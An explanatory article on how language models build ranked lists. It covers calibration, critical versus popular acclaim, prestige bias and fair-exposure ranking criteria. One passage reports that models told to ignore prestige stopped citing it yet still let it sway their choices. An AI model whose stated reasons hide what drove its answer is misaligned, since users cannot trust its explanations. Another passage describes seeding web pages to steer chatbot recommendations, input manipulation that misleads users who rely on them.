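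Lists behave differently from single answers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten draws in one call, its error was no more than 0.05 on any of four tasks. But in a related test with lists of 20, it wrote almost the same sequence every time. The draws were abstract options such as letters and digits, so the result may not fully apply to lists of people. Still, it suggests that a model could give a minority group the right share of each list and yet name the same two members of that group to everyone. That would be consistent with the audits of writers and films, where a few names appeared on nearly every list.

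Developers can train a model to follow a distribution more closely. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, scored each answer in a batch by how rare it was relative to its target:

reward = 2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other answers in the batch)

If the target is 80 percent A and 20 percent B, and 90 percent of the other answers name someone from A, another A answer gets a reward of −0.2 and a B answer gets +0.2. Arabi and colleagues tested the method on a small Qwen model and a biased coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time. Training cut the model's probability of heads from 68 percent to 4 percent, still eight times the target. On their wider set of targets, the best method without training removed only 19 percent of the error. The reward needs a target share for every answer, so somebody has to choose the distribution first.

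### Invented workers and invented authors

Models also invent people, and researchers can compare those people with real populations without deciding who is best. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations, then compared the profiles with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave the same gender to every worker, GPT-4 to 99 percent of workers and Gemini 2.5 to 89 percent.

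In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, most of the invented workers belonged to the gender that is the minority in the real job. In 20 of those 27, the invented majority was female. Women are 23 percent of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 78 percent of its engineers women, while the real share is 15 percent. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that some developers' efforts to increase diversity had overcorrected. Amplification can therefore exaggerate a developer's adjustment as well as a historical majority.

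The results for race were further from the labour statistics. Averaged over jobs and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the shares of Hispanic and Asian workers were 17 and 12 points too high. Gemini's profiles were spread over racial groups almost as evenly as the real workforce, so their diversity was realistic, but their parity was poor because the racial shares within jobs did not match the real ones. For example, 99.9 percent of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

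The author names that models invented came much closer to the real shares. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), Zhong, Yirga and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. The prompt did not allow the models to decline, and they got almost every name wrong for the least cited papers. The researchers then sorted the surnames into 12 ethnic categories with an automatic classifier, a rough method. Chinese names made up 16.2 percent of the author names in a collection of 1.9 million papers and 17.3 percent of the invented ones.

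Counting each distinct invented name once gave a looser match. English and other Western names were then about one and a half times as common as in the collection, and Russian names only about two thirds as common. For some groups, the models produced the right total but used a narrower range of names.

The difference between the two studies is probably partly due to their prompts. Van der Linden and colleagues repeated one request up to 10,000 times for each job, so a model's most likely answer could recur every time. Zhong and colleagues used a new title in every question, and different titles make different names most likely. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that rewording open-ended survey questions made most models' answers much more varied, while changing spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Testing a model by repeating one question may therefore show more amplification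 than its users encounter across all their questions.

Mirroring is also a limited measure of truth, because a list can match every group's share of the record and still be wrong about every person on it. The invented authors had surnames in roughly the right proportions, but the people named had not written the papers.

### Calibration

Recommender researchers have a method for making a list match given proportions, and they usually start from the work of Steck, who worked at Netflix. In Steck's example, a viewer has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, so a *calibrated* list of ten should have about seven romances and three action films. Ranking by probability instead fills all ten places with romances. The viewer is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 times as likely to want romance as action, but in a large set of film ratings, the most popular title in a genre was only about 2.1 times as likely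 to be watched as the tenth, so even the tenth romance ranks above the most popular action film.

Steck measures how far a list is from its target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C(p, q) = Σ p(g) log[p(g)/q(g)]

Here p(g) is the target share of group g and q(g) is its share of the list, after a small adjustment that stops q from being zero. With a target of 80/20 and Steck's adjustment, a list of ten scores 0 if it has two B authors, 0.03 if it has three, 0.04 if it has one and 0.74 if it has none. The measure tolerates small departures and punishes complete absence heavily. To build a list, the program then looks for the set of items I that maximises

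(1 − λ) × (total predicted score of I) − λ × C(p, q)

A higher λ (lambda) puts more weight on proportion. In Steck's experiments with ten-film lists, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut the average divergence from 0.68 to 0.27. Recall, the share of films held back for testing that the list included, fell only from 20.9 to 19.9 percent. At a λ of 0.99, the divergence was 0.05, but recall had fallen to 9 percent, less than half its original level.

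A proportional list can even be the best one for a viewer. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers someone who will watch only one film and might want either a romance or an action film. A tenth romance adds little for this viewer, but a first action film gives them something to watch if they don't want a romance. Under the paper's assumptions about how film quality varies, the best list is exactly proportional.

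These arguments depend on where the proportions come from. Steck's 70/30 split records what the viewer chose, whereas an 80/20 split in a literary record may reflect who could afford to write and whose books libraries kept. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers that shares Steck's title, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) point out that even a user's own old preferences may no longer matter, and that calibration can make a list less diverse if the user's past choices were all alike. Similarly, if a profession once shut a group out, a list calibrated to its past membership would shut that group out again.

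Calibration suits a request for ten *typical* Victorian novelists, because a typical set resembles its pool, and C measures how closely. It also suits a teacher who wants a representative class reading list, or a writer who needs believable names for a fictional 1850s publisher. Calibrating a list of the *best* means replacing some authors with others who rank lower by the list's own criteria, unless the shares already match.

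### Questions about the record

An answer should mirror the distribution of the past when the question is about the historical record, such as who published novels in a given decade, what a profession looked like, or which sort of person usually won a prize. Changing the shares would make those answers false. For a list of the best, the objection to silently changing the distribution still applies, but it is a reason to tell readers what the model did, not a reason to guarantee any group a particular share.

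A list that mirrors a distribution must also state which one it uses. The same set of books fared differently when compared with canons, publishing, the population and equal shares. Van der Linden and colleagues could compare only two genders and four racial groups because the official labour statistics covered no others, and they warn that matching those statistics would not make a model fair. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) adds that members of a group may disagree about whether a portrayal of them is accurate, so someone has to decide whose view counts.

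Stating the reference may also help readers accept the result. *Synthetic History* (2025), which examines how image generators depict the past, cites research suggesting that people are more receptive to diversity in generated images when its context is clear. A list could include that context in one line, such as "ten novelists, chosen to match the share of women among English-language fiction writers in 1850". Readers could then see the chosen year and pool and dispute either one.

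## Should acclaim decide who is best?

Following acclaim fits a request for the "best" more closely than mirroring the past does, because a review or poll vote is at least an attempt to judge quality. But popular and critical acclaim often favour different works, and either can go to works that don't deserve it.

### Many judges or good judges

The main argument for popular acclaim is that it combines many people's opinions. Suppose each reader's opinion of a novel equals its merit plus a personal error, and the errors are independent and average zero. The average of n opinions then has a typical error 1/√n as large as a single opinion's, so the average of 10,000 readers' opinions is off by about a hundredth as much as one reader's. A crowd can also include people whom prize juries leave out, and most of its members have no friends or rivals among the writers being judged.

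The argument depends on independence. If any two readers' errors have a correlation of r, then n readers are only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 readers are worth about five. If all the readers share a prejudice against women writers, that part of the error stays the same size however many of them there are. Sales have a further weakness. People usually buy a book before they read it, so ratings are a better record of what readers thought.

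David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) makes the classic case for trusting good judges instead. Hume agreed that beauty lies in the mind, not in the object, but denied that this makes all tastes equal. He thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain. In his view, some qualities in a work are naturally suited to please, but it takes skill to notice them. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other iron, and people laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

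Hume says a good judge has sound sense, a delicate taste, practice in the art, wide experience of other works and no prejudice. He takes the standard of taste to be the "joint verdict" of such judges, which time helps to reveal. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but the reputation fades because foreigners and later generations don't share the prejudice. In terms of the formula, distance in time and place lowers the correlation between the judges' errors.

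Late recognition does happen. The British magazine *Sight and Sound* has polled critics on the greatest films every ten years since 1952. Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo* (1958) first reached the top ten in 1982, two years after his death, and came first in 2012, according to BFI's *Hitchcock's Vertigo Topples Citizen Kane to Become New 'Greatest Film'* (2012). Yasujiro Ozu's *Tokyo Story* (1953) became known in the West largely through a 1958 showing in London, as Antenna's *The 2012 Sight & Sound Poll* (2012) recounts. Six critics voted for it in 1962, and by 1992 it was third. Without that showing, recognition might have taken much longer. A work can be recognized late only if someone keeps, reprints or translates it, and the prejudice that denied a writer good reviews can also prevent her work from being reprinted.

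Philosophers have also doubted whether anyone can identify Hume's judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes an apparent circle: the best works are those that good critics endorse, and good critics are those who endorse the best works. Hume's five qualities offer a way out, because people can check a critic's experience without first agreeing on the best books. But it still takes another good judge to decide whether a critic's taste is delicate enough. Hume replied that these are questions of fact, which people can argue over like any others. His confidence in his own judgments wasn't always justified. He thought it as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison as to call Ogilby the equal of Milton, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now at least as well known as anything Addison wrote. Practice and comparison also require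 leisure and access to books, so groups that lacked the chance to write often couldn't become good critics either.

Even perfect judges might not agree on a ranking. Hume accepted that some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and most people respond more readily to the customs of their own age and country. His theory therefore gives more support to broad agreement that certain writers are great than to a numbered list.

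### Which kind of acclaim do models follow?

Models learn from both fans and critics, but when they have to choose, they tend to pick the films that critics praise. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) assembled 200 films in three sets. Forty were both in the top 1,000 of a website that combines critics' lists and ballots and among the highest-earning films of all time. Eighty appeared only on the critics' list, and eighty only on the box-office list. The films on only the critics' list were much more obscure, with a median of about 26,000 votes from users of the film database IMDb, compared with about 313,000 for those on only the box-office list and 1.24 million for those on both.

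Jee and Shaw showed eight models two titles at a time, with their years, and asked which film they preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B". Each model made 20,000 choices in five runs, which gives 160,000 in all. Since 200 films form 19,900 possible pairs and each run had only 4,000 comparisons, many films never met within a run. To rank them all, Jee and Shaw used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each film i a strength πᵢ and sets the chance that it beats film j at

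P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A film with a strength of 3 should beat a film with a strength of 1 in three choices out of four. A program adjusts the strengths until each film's expected number of wins matches its actual number, so a win against a strong film counts for more than a win against a weak one.

The table gives the share of direct contests that the critics' films won against the commercial hits.

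| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 77.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| OpenAI | 70.3% (GPT-5.4 Nano) | 87.8% (GPT-5.4) |
| Alibaba | 66.3% (Qwen2.5-Turbo) | 79.7% (Qwen2.5-Plus) |
| Mistral | 77.1% (Mistral Small 3.2) | 84.1% (Mistral Large 3) |

These percentages cover only the pairs of films that were compared. After an initial phase, the program mostly paired films of similar strength, which probably pulled the figures towards 50 percent.

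The larger model in each pair favoured the critics' films more. One explanation is that larger models know more about obscure films. That fits the results for OpenAI and Mistral, whose larger and smaller models differed little when choosing between a famous, acclaimed film and a commercial hit. It doesn't fully fit the results for Anthropic and Alibaba, whose larger models also chose the famous, acclaimed films more often, by 11.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

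The hits had about twelve times as many IMDb votes as the critics' films, so fame alone cannot explain the results. Films with both kinds of success beat the hits in 76.6 to 91.4 percent of contests, so the models were not simply biased against commercial cinema. With era and vote counts held constant, the hits scored 0.80 standard deviations below the films with both kinds of success. When Jee and Shaw also controlled for IMDb users' ratings, the gap shrank to 0.15. The models mostly gave low scores to hits that audiences had also rated poorly. High earnings and high ratings are therefore different kinds of popular acclaim. However, the people who rate an obscure art film have probably sought it out and may be easier to please.

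The rankings depended heavily on the wording of the request. Asking the four larger models which film they preferred, which they liked more or which was closer to their taste produced similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.85. Asking which film they would recommend to a general audience produced a very different ranking, with a correlation of 0.26 to 0.31 with the others. A user who asks for "the best films to watch" hasn't said which ranking they want, so the model has to infer it.

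One of the critics' films, *Twenty Years Later*, a 1984 Brazilian documentary, ranked near the bottom with *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2*. According to Sight and Sound's *Poll position* (2023), critics from Latin America gave it unusually strong support in the magazine's 2022 poll. One film proves little, but "critical acclaim" in an English-language record may leave out critics elsewhere. Jee and Shaw tested only films, only in English, and used choices between two films rather than "best of" lists.

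### How an early lead grows

*Cumulative advantage* is a process in which early success attracts attention, which brings more success. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and listeners choose between them in proportion to the downloads so far. After the first choice, the leader has two downloads out of three, so the next listener picks it with a probability of 2/3. The shares eventually settle, but every final split is equally likely. One time in five, one of the songs ends up with at least 90 percent of the downloads. If one song starts with four downloads and the other with one, the first ends up with 80 percent on average, although it is no better. An audience that only copied would therefore preserve, on average, any head start one group had.

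Real listeners also judge songs for themselves. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured how much listeners are influenced by seeing what others chose. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could compare how the same songs fared in each.

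The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who could see the download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose without counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, where the counts were more prominent.

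Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, whose members couldn't see other people's choices. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Because this measure reflects the taste of a mostly teenage audience, the experiment shows how acclaim can differ from taste, not from merit in some deeper sense. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and critics also play a part.

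Great acclaim is therefore fair evidence that a work isn't bad, but weak evidence that it is better than a good work that never caught on. Chatbots may strengthen the effect, because a model that puts the same few names on nearly every list gives all its users the same signal, as if they all lived in one of the eight worlds and could not see the others.

### A different electorate, a different winner

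Critics influence one another too. In the 2002 Sight and Sound poll, most votes for Dziga Vertov's *Man with a Movie Camera* came from university professors, and Antenna suggests that some of the film's additional votes in 2012 came from their students.

The result also depends on who votes. In 2002 the magazine polled 144 people. For 2012, its editor, Nick James, said in remarks carried by Fandor that he wanted to abandon the "somewhat elitist exclusivity" of earlier polls, and 846 people took part. For 2022, 88 advisers helped draw up a list of nearly 4,000 people to invite, and 1,639 voted. The figures below come from BFI's *Revealed* (2022), published by the British Film Institute, which owns the magazine, and from the earlier BFI announcement and Sight and Sound's analysis. The 21 percent is calculated from that analysis.

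| | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in the critics' poll | 846 | 1,639 |
| Critics' winner | *Vertigo* | *Jeanne Dielman* |
| Directors' winner | *Tokyo Story* | *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
| Films by women in the critics' top 100 | 2 | 11 |
| Films by Black filmmakers in the critics' top 100 | 1 | 7 |
| Films from outside Europe and North America in the critics' top 100 | 13 | 19 |
| Critics' poll voters from Asia, Latin America and Africa | about 21% | 17% |

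*Jeanne Dielman*, Chantal Akerman's film about a widow's daily routine, rose from 36th to first. BFI attributed the greater variety of the 2022 list partly to the wider electorate and partly to streaming and discs, which made films easier to see. The share of voters from Asia, Latin America and Africa fell while more films from outside Europe and North America reached the top 100, so a more international electorate can't be the whole explanation. Critics don't always favour films from their own country. No Japanese film received more than one vote from the seven critics in Japan, yet seven Japanese films made the top 100.

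Opinion also changed in the ten years between the two polls, so comparing groups that voted in the same year shows the effect of who votes more clearly. Film directors vote separately, and both times they chose a different winner from the critics. Canon Fodder's *Being a post-mortem on Sight & Sound's disastrous 2022 survey*, an anonymous and openly hostile recount, found that fewer than half of the 2022 voters were professional critics. Among those critics alone, *Vertigo* came first and *Jeanne Dielman* second. If the recount is right, including archivists, programmers and academics in the critics' poll changed the winner.

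A film can also win with the support of a minority of voters. *Jeanne Dielman* was on about 13 percent of the ballots by Canon Fodder's count. In 2012, *Vertigo* won with 23 percent, and *Man with a Movie Camera* needed only 8 percent to reach the top ten. Voters could decide for themselves whether "greatest" meant historically important, artistically outstanding or personally affecting. The top 100 as a whole was steadier. Criterion's *Midweek Update* (2022) quotes the critic Richard Brody, who was surprised by how similar it was to the 2012 list. A poll like this identifies a group of much-admired films more reliably than it identifies the best of them.

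The rise from two films by women to eleven could mean that new voters noticed good films that earlier voters had overlooked, or that some of them wanted more women on the list, as Canon Fodder argues. The vote totals fit either explanation. In *Poll position* (Sight and Sound, May 2023), a columnist raised the same question about Claire Denis's *Beau travail*, which climbed from 78th to seventh, but did not answer it.

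### Prestige with the content held fixed

Researchers can test whether a model responds to prestige itself by changing only the credentials attached to a work. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues did this with computer-science papers in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026). They wrote 250 research questions, gave eight models ten papers for each, and asked which paper best addressed the question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, authors, place of publication and citation count, as well as the authors' universities and citation records. In a second version, the researchers swapped the credentials of high- and low-prestige papers but left the titles and abstracts unchanged. In a third, they inflated the credentials of papers of middling prestige.

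Exchanging the credentials changed 39.2 percent of the models' choices, and inflating them changed 21.7 percent. The most prestigious papers made up 30 percent of the candidates but received 52.1 percent of the recommendations under their real credentials and 32.5 percent after the exchange. Much of the models' preference for these papers therefore came from the credentials rather than the abstracts.

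The models didn't always favor prestige, however. After the exchange, only 40.9 percent of the changed choices went to a paper with higher apparent prestige. After the inflation, the figure was 68.2 percent, but the models chose the inflated papers 27.1 percent of the time, close to the 25.6 percent expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Some of the changes were probably random, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. The exchange changed 22.4 percent of GPT-5.4's choices and 63.2 percent of the choices made by Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

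The models had to say which paper best addressed a question, and putting a more prestigious conference's name on a paper doesn't make it more relevant. A reader who has only an abstract may still reasonably treat acceptance by a demanding conference as evidence of good work.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model released in 2024, had a similar weakness when judging quality. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, asked it to review identical manuscripts under invented authors' names. It gave lower quality scores in every field when the author was listed at a little-known university instead of Harvard or Stanford.

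### Manufactured acclaim

If signs of acclaim influence people and models, someone will try to fake them. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a later music experiment with 12,207 participants. The researchers reversed the songs' popularity ranking, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the reversal did not last across the whole market, partly because the very best songs recovered.

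A chatbot that searches the web is open to a similar trick, because anyone can publish a page of "the ten best" consultants and put themselves first. Researchers disagree about how well such methods work. Jinadu and colleagues report that Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40 percent. Puerto and colleagues found in 2025 that such methods were largely ineffective in conversational search compared with ordinary search optimisation. As more pages adopted them, pages gained visibility at one another's expense.

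*Who Gets Named*, whose author works for an AI-visibility company, tested four models with web search in July 2026 by asking them to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in several European countries. The models named an individual in 25.8 percent of 2,400 answers. The share of citations that went to individuals' own websites was 2.6 percentage points higher in those answers than in the rest. Self-promotion could explain this, or the models may have chosen the names first and then cited those people's sites. The share of citations to company-owned pages was about the same whether or not the models named an individual.

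A published article can also shape a list without any deceit, as one in Harper's Bazaar may have done with the lists of lesbian films. The main concern is whether the model gives every page equal weight, since a company's list that ranks the company first is an advertisement, and an unsigned web page is easier to fake than a poll with named voters.

### A verdict that readers can check

Defenders of acclaim can accept all these faults and still argue that it is better than a model's own opinion, because readers can check it. A reader who learns that *Vertigo* won the 2012 Sight and Sound poll can look up the result, see who voted and decide how much their opinions matter. Canon Fodder objects to the 2022 winner, and could test that objection against the ballots. Readers can't do this when a model declares *Vertigo* the greatest film, because there are no ballots or voters to examine.

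The reasons a model gives don't fill this gap, because it can stop mentioning prestige and still be influenced by it. Jinadu and colleagues also told the models to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstracts. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6 to 7.6 percent, but the share of choices that changed with the credentials fell only from 44.2 to 31.4 percent. A milder instruction cut the mentions to 13.4 percent, but the choices of the three most advanced models changed with the credentials slightly more often.

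Attribution works only if the model identifies its source correctly. *Who Gets Named* cites earlier research in which sources supported generated answers less often than the presentation implied. Even a correct attribution doesn't remove the voters' bias, but it lets readers see where that bias might come from. A list headed "the ten films named most often by 1,639 critics, academics and programmers in 2022, 17 percent of them from Asia, Latin America and Africa" makes a narrower claim than "the ten greatest films", and readers can check it.

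## What do fair-ranking criteria ask of a list?

Acclaim may settle which names belong on a list, but the names still need an order, and readers give the most attention to the top. Researchers working on search engines, hiring sites and recommender systems have defined exact conditions for a fair order, most of them since 2017. The central quantity is *exposure*, the expected attention an item receives from its position. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes ranking as distributing exposure over items, with sorting by relevance as a special case.

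### A small gap in merit, a large gap in exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, explain the problem with six applicants for a software job. In a slightly altered version of their example, group A has three candidates with merit scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 (A1, A2 and A3), and group B has three with 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77 (B1, B2 and B3). A score of 0.82 means that 82 percent of the employers who search would find the applicant suitable. A common assumption is that position j has exposure

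v(j) = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

The six places then have exposures of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. Sorting by merit puts everyone in A above everyone in B, so A's members get an average exposure of 0.71 and B's get 0.39. A has 1.04 times B's merit and 1.8 times B's exposure. B's shortfall is 45 percent. (Singh and Joachims put it at 30 percent, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

Sorting by merit has a good defence. Suppose the employer's utility is the sum of each candidate's merit times the exposure of their place. Sorting by merit then maximises utility whatever the exact weights, as long as higher places get more attention. In this example, though, the employer loses little from a different order, since even the reverse order, with the weakest candidate first, delivers 98.5 percent of the maximum. Reversing the order matters far more to B3, whose exposure rises from 0.36 to 1.00.

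### Representation floors

A representation floor can apply to a list as a whole or to every opening stretch of it. The survey of fair ranking by Zehlike and colleagues illustrates the difference with eight university applicants, four men and four women. The top four by score are three men and one woman, who ranks third. If women must make up at least half of the top four as a whole, the next-best woman replaces the lowest-scoring man. Applying the same floor to every opening stretch also moves the first woman up to second place, so a reader who stops after two names has seen one man and one woman.

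Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA∗IR*, worked out the best-known version of the stricter rule. They imagine filling each place by tossing a weighted coin that picks a member of the protected group with probability p. An opening stretch of k places with m protected members passes if a result that low or lower isn't too improbable:

F(m; k, p) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ > α

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of k, and α is the chosen limit. The list passes only if every opening stretch passes. A long list faces many such tests, and a fair list could easily fail at least one of them by chance, so the method uses a lower α for longer lists.

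With p = 0.5, α = 0.1 and B as the protected group, a fair coin leaves B out of the first three places 12.5 percent of the time, which passes, and out of the first four 6.25 percent of the time, which fails. The list therefore needs a B member by fourth place. The merit-sorted list already has B1 there, so the floor changes nothing. The rule rejects only lists that a fair coin would rarely produce, and six places provide little evidence. At p = 0.6, B1 must move up to third. At p = 0.7, the groups alternate (A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3), but A still gets 1.33 times as much exposure as B because it has the first place in each pair.

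The method for building the list keeps each group in order of merit and, at each place, takes the best remaining candidate from either group unless the floor requires someone from B. Anyone who loses a place can see which less qualified candidate went ahead of them. The share p has to come from a source outside the method, such as a law or a voluntary commitment. Spain, for example, requires women to make up at least 40 percent of the candidates in voting districts above a certain size.

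Later work has extended floors to lists that combine several rankings. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) gives an efficient method for finding the best combined top-k list that meets such a rule, which would suit a list built from several critics' polls. However, *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) points out that measures based on group shares at successive cut-offs reach their maximum when the groups are balanced, so a poor score doesn't reveal which group the list favours.

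### Equal exposure and exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims judge a policy over many answers instead of a single list. Let P(i, j) be the probability that an answer puts candidate i in place j. The candidate's exposure is then

Exposure(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) v(j)

*Equal group exposure* requires the average of this quantity to be the same for A and B. No single order of the six candidates can achieve this, because the group with the first place gets at least 1.00 + 0.39 + 0.36 = 1.74, more than half of the total exposure of 3.30, even if its other two members come last.

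Mixing two orders can give the groups equal exposure. Suppose half the answers list A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3 and the other half swap each pair, giving B1, A1, B2, A2, B3, A3. Group A's average exposure is 0.63 and B's is 0.47 in the first order, and the figures are reversed in the second. Over many answers, both groups average 0.55. Utility falls by 0.4 percent, the smallest possible loss for any policy with equal group exposure in this example. For larger problems, Singh and Joachims use linear programming to find the best probabilities, then break them down into a mix of ordinary orders.

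Equal exposure takes no account of merit. If B's three scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the policy would be the same, and every second name would be nearly useless to the employer. Singh and Joachims therefore also define *merit-proportional exposure*, which requires

Exposure(A) / Merit(A) = Exposure(B) / Merit(B)

where each term is a group average. In the original example, A should get 1.04 times as much exposure as B. The order that starts with A1 then appears in 57 percent of answers and the one that starts with B1 in 43 percent.

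It can be impossible to give each group exposure in proportion to its merit. If B's scores are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, A has about 40 times B's merit, but even the most unequal ordering of the six candidates gives A only 1.8 times B's exposure. Adding other candidates to the list widens the range of possible ratios. Singh and Joachims also offer a version in which each group's clicks, instead of its exposure, are proportional to its merit. For the six candidates, this is almost the same as equal exposure, because better candidates already get more clicks from the same exposure.

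### From groups to individuals

A ranking policy can treat groups equally and still give individuals of similar merit very different exposure. Under the half-and-half policy, A1's exposure is 0.82 and A3's is 0.37, although their merit scores are 0.82 and 0.80. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this and note that their method can treat each person as a group of one.

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, start with individuals and add up fairness over a series of rankings. If a(i, t) is the attention that person i gets in ranking t, and r(i, t) is that person's relevance, then the ratio

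Σₜ a(i, t) / Σₜ r(i, t)

should be the same for everyone. To measure the shortfall, they scale attention and relevance so that each sums to 1 in every ranking. They then add up the absolute differences between each person's total attention and total relevance. The merit-sorted list of six adds about 0.30 to this gap every time it appears, so a thousand identical answers leave a gap of about 300. Their method keeps a running account instead. Before each new ranking, it moves up the people whom earlier rankings short-changed, as long as the quality of the list stays above a set minimum.

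Evening out can take a long time. Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings in three cities, including 1,728 in Geneva. When they assumed that only the first place gets any attention, the gap came close to zero only about once every n rankings, where n is the number of listings. Evening out took even longer in data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where each person appeared in few rankings.

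Adding up over different requests also allows compensation in the wrong place. A novelist who got too little exposure on lists of novelists could make up for it on lists of gardeners. To prevent this, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, judge each request separately. Their principle is that items of the same relevance grade should have the same *expected exposure*, meaning their average exposure over repeated answers to that request. They measure departures from it by

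Σᵢ (εᵢ − εᵢ*)²

where εᵢ is the item's expected exposure and εᵢ* is the average exposure of the places that its grade should occupy. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives a version for recommender systems.

The result depends heavily on where one grade ends and the next begins. If scores from 0.77 to 0.82 count as one grade, all six candidates should get an exposure of 0.55. A fixed merit order departs from that by 0.29, and the half-and-half policy does only a little better, at 0.22. If the dividing line falls just below 0.80, the A candidates should share the top three places and the B candidates the bottom three, which leaves the gap between the groups the same as under sorting. If every score is a separate grade, the fixed merit order fully satisfies the principle. Setting the grades therefore requires deciding how finely merit can be distinguished,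 and there is no agreed scale for novelists.

The table shows what each criterion does to the six candidates. The last column gives the highest and lowest exposure of any individual.

| Criterion | A's average | B's average | Highest and lowest individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by merit, or a floor with p = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 1.00 and 0.36 |
| Floor with p = 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.00 and 0.36 |
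| Equal group exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 and 0.37 |
| Merit-proportional exposure for groups | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.84 and 0.37 |
| Merit-proportional exposure for individuals | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 and 0.53 |
| Equal expected exposure, one grade | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| Equal expected exposure, two grades | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.71 and 0.39 |

### Millions of separate answers

A newspaper has to put the same name first for all its readers, but a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user. If a million people ask about the six candidates, half can see A1 first and half B1, so the groups get equal exposure even though each answer favours one of them. Anyone can check such a policy by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the exposure. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a similar shared test for search systems, in which each system returned many rankings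 for the same query and the organisers scored the expected exposure of groups of authors.

The audits suggest that chatbots don't vary their lists much by default, and telling them to may not help. In the 70-to-30 test by Jang and colleagues, the instruction worsened the imbalance, raising the ratio between the probabilities of the model's most likely answer and the next from about 665 to about 2.5 million. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports similar all-or-nothing behaviour in every model tested. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that models follow a distribution better when they can see their earlier draws, but separate users don't share a conversation, so the model has no earlier answers to balance.

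For a fixed set of candidates, ordinary software can use a random number to choose the order before the model writes anything. Singh and Joachims suggest tying that number to the user's identity, so that someone who asks twice gets the same list. An open request such as "ten great novelists" is harder, because nobody has listed all the acceptable answers in advance. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about open requests in general. Its training improved sampling in 12 models, but on mathematical distributions rather than lists of people.

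Random variation also needs a target, such as representativeness. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) warns that random variation can move irrelevant items up the list. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) applied exposure criteria to the documents that a model retrieves before it writes, and compared four ways of ranking them, with 80 trials each. The average disparity in exposure was 41.9 percent with standard ranking and 40.8 percent with random ranking, a difference that was not statistically significant. The disparity fell to 4.3 percent when the random ranking also had to be representative.

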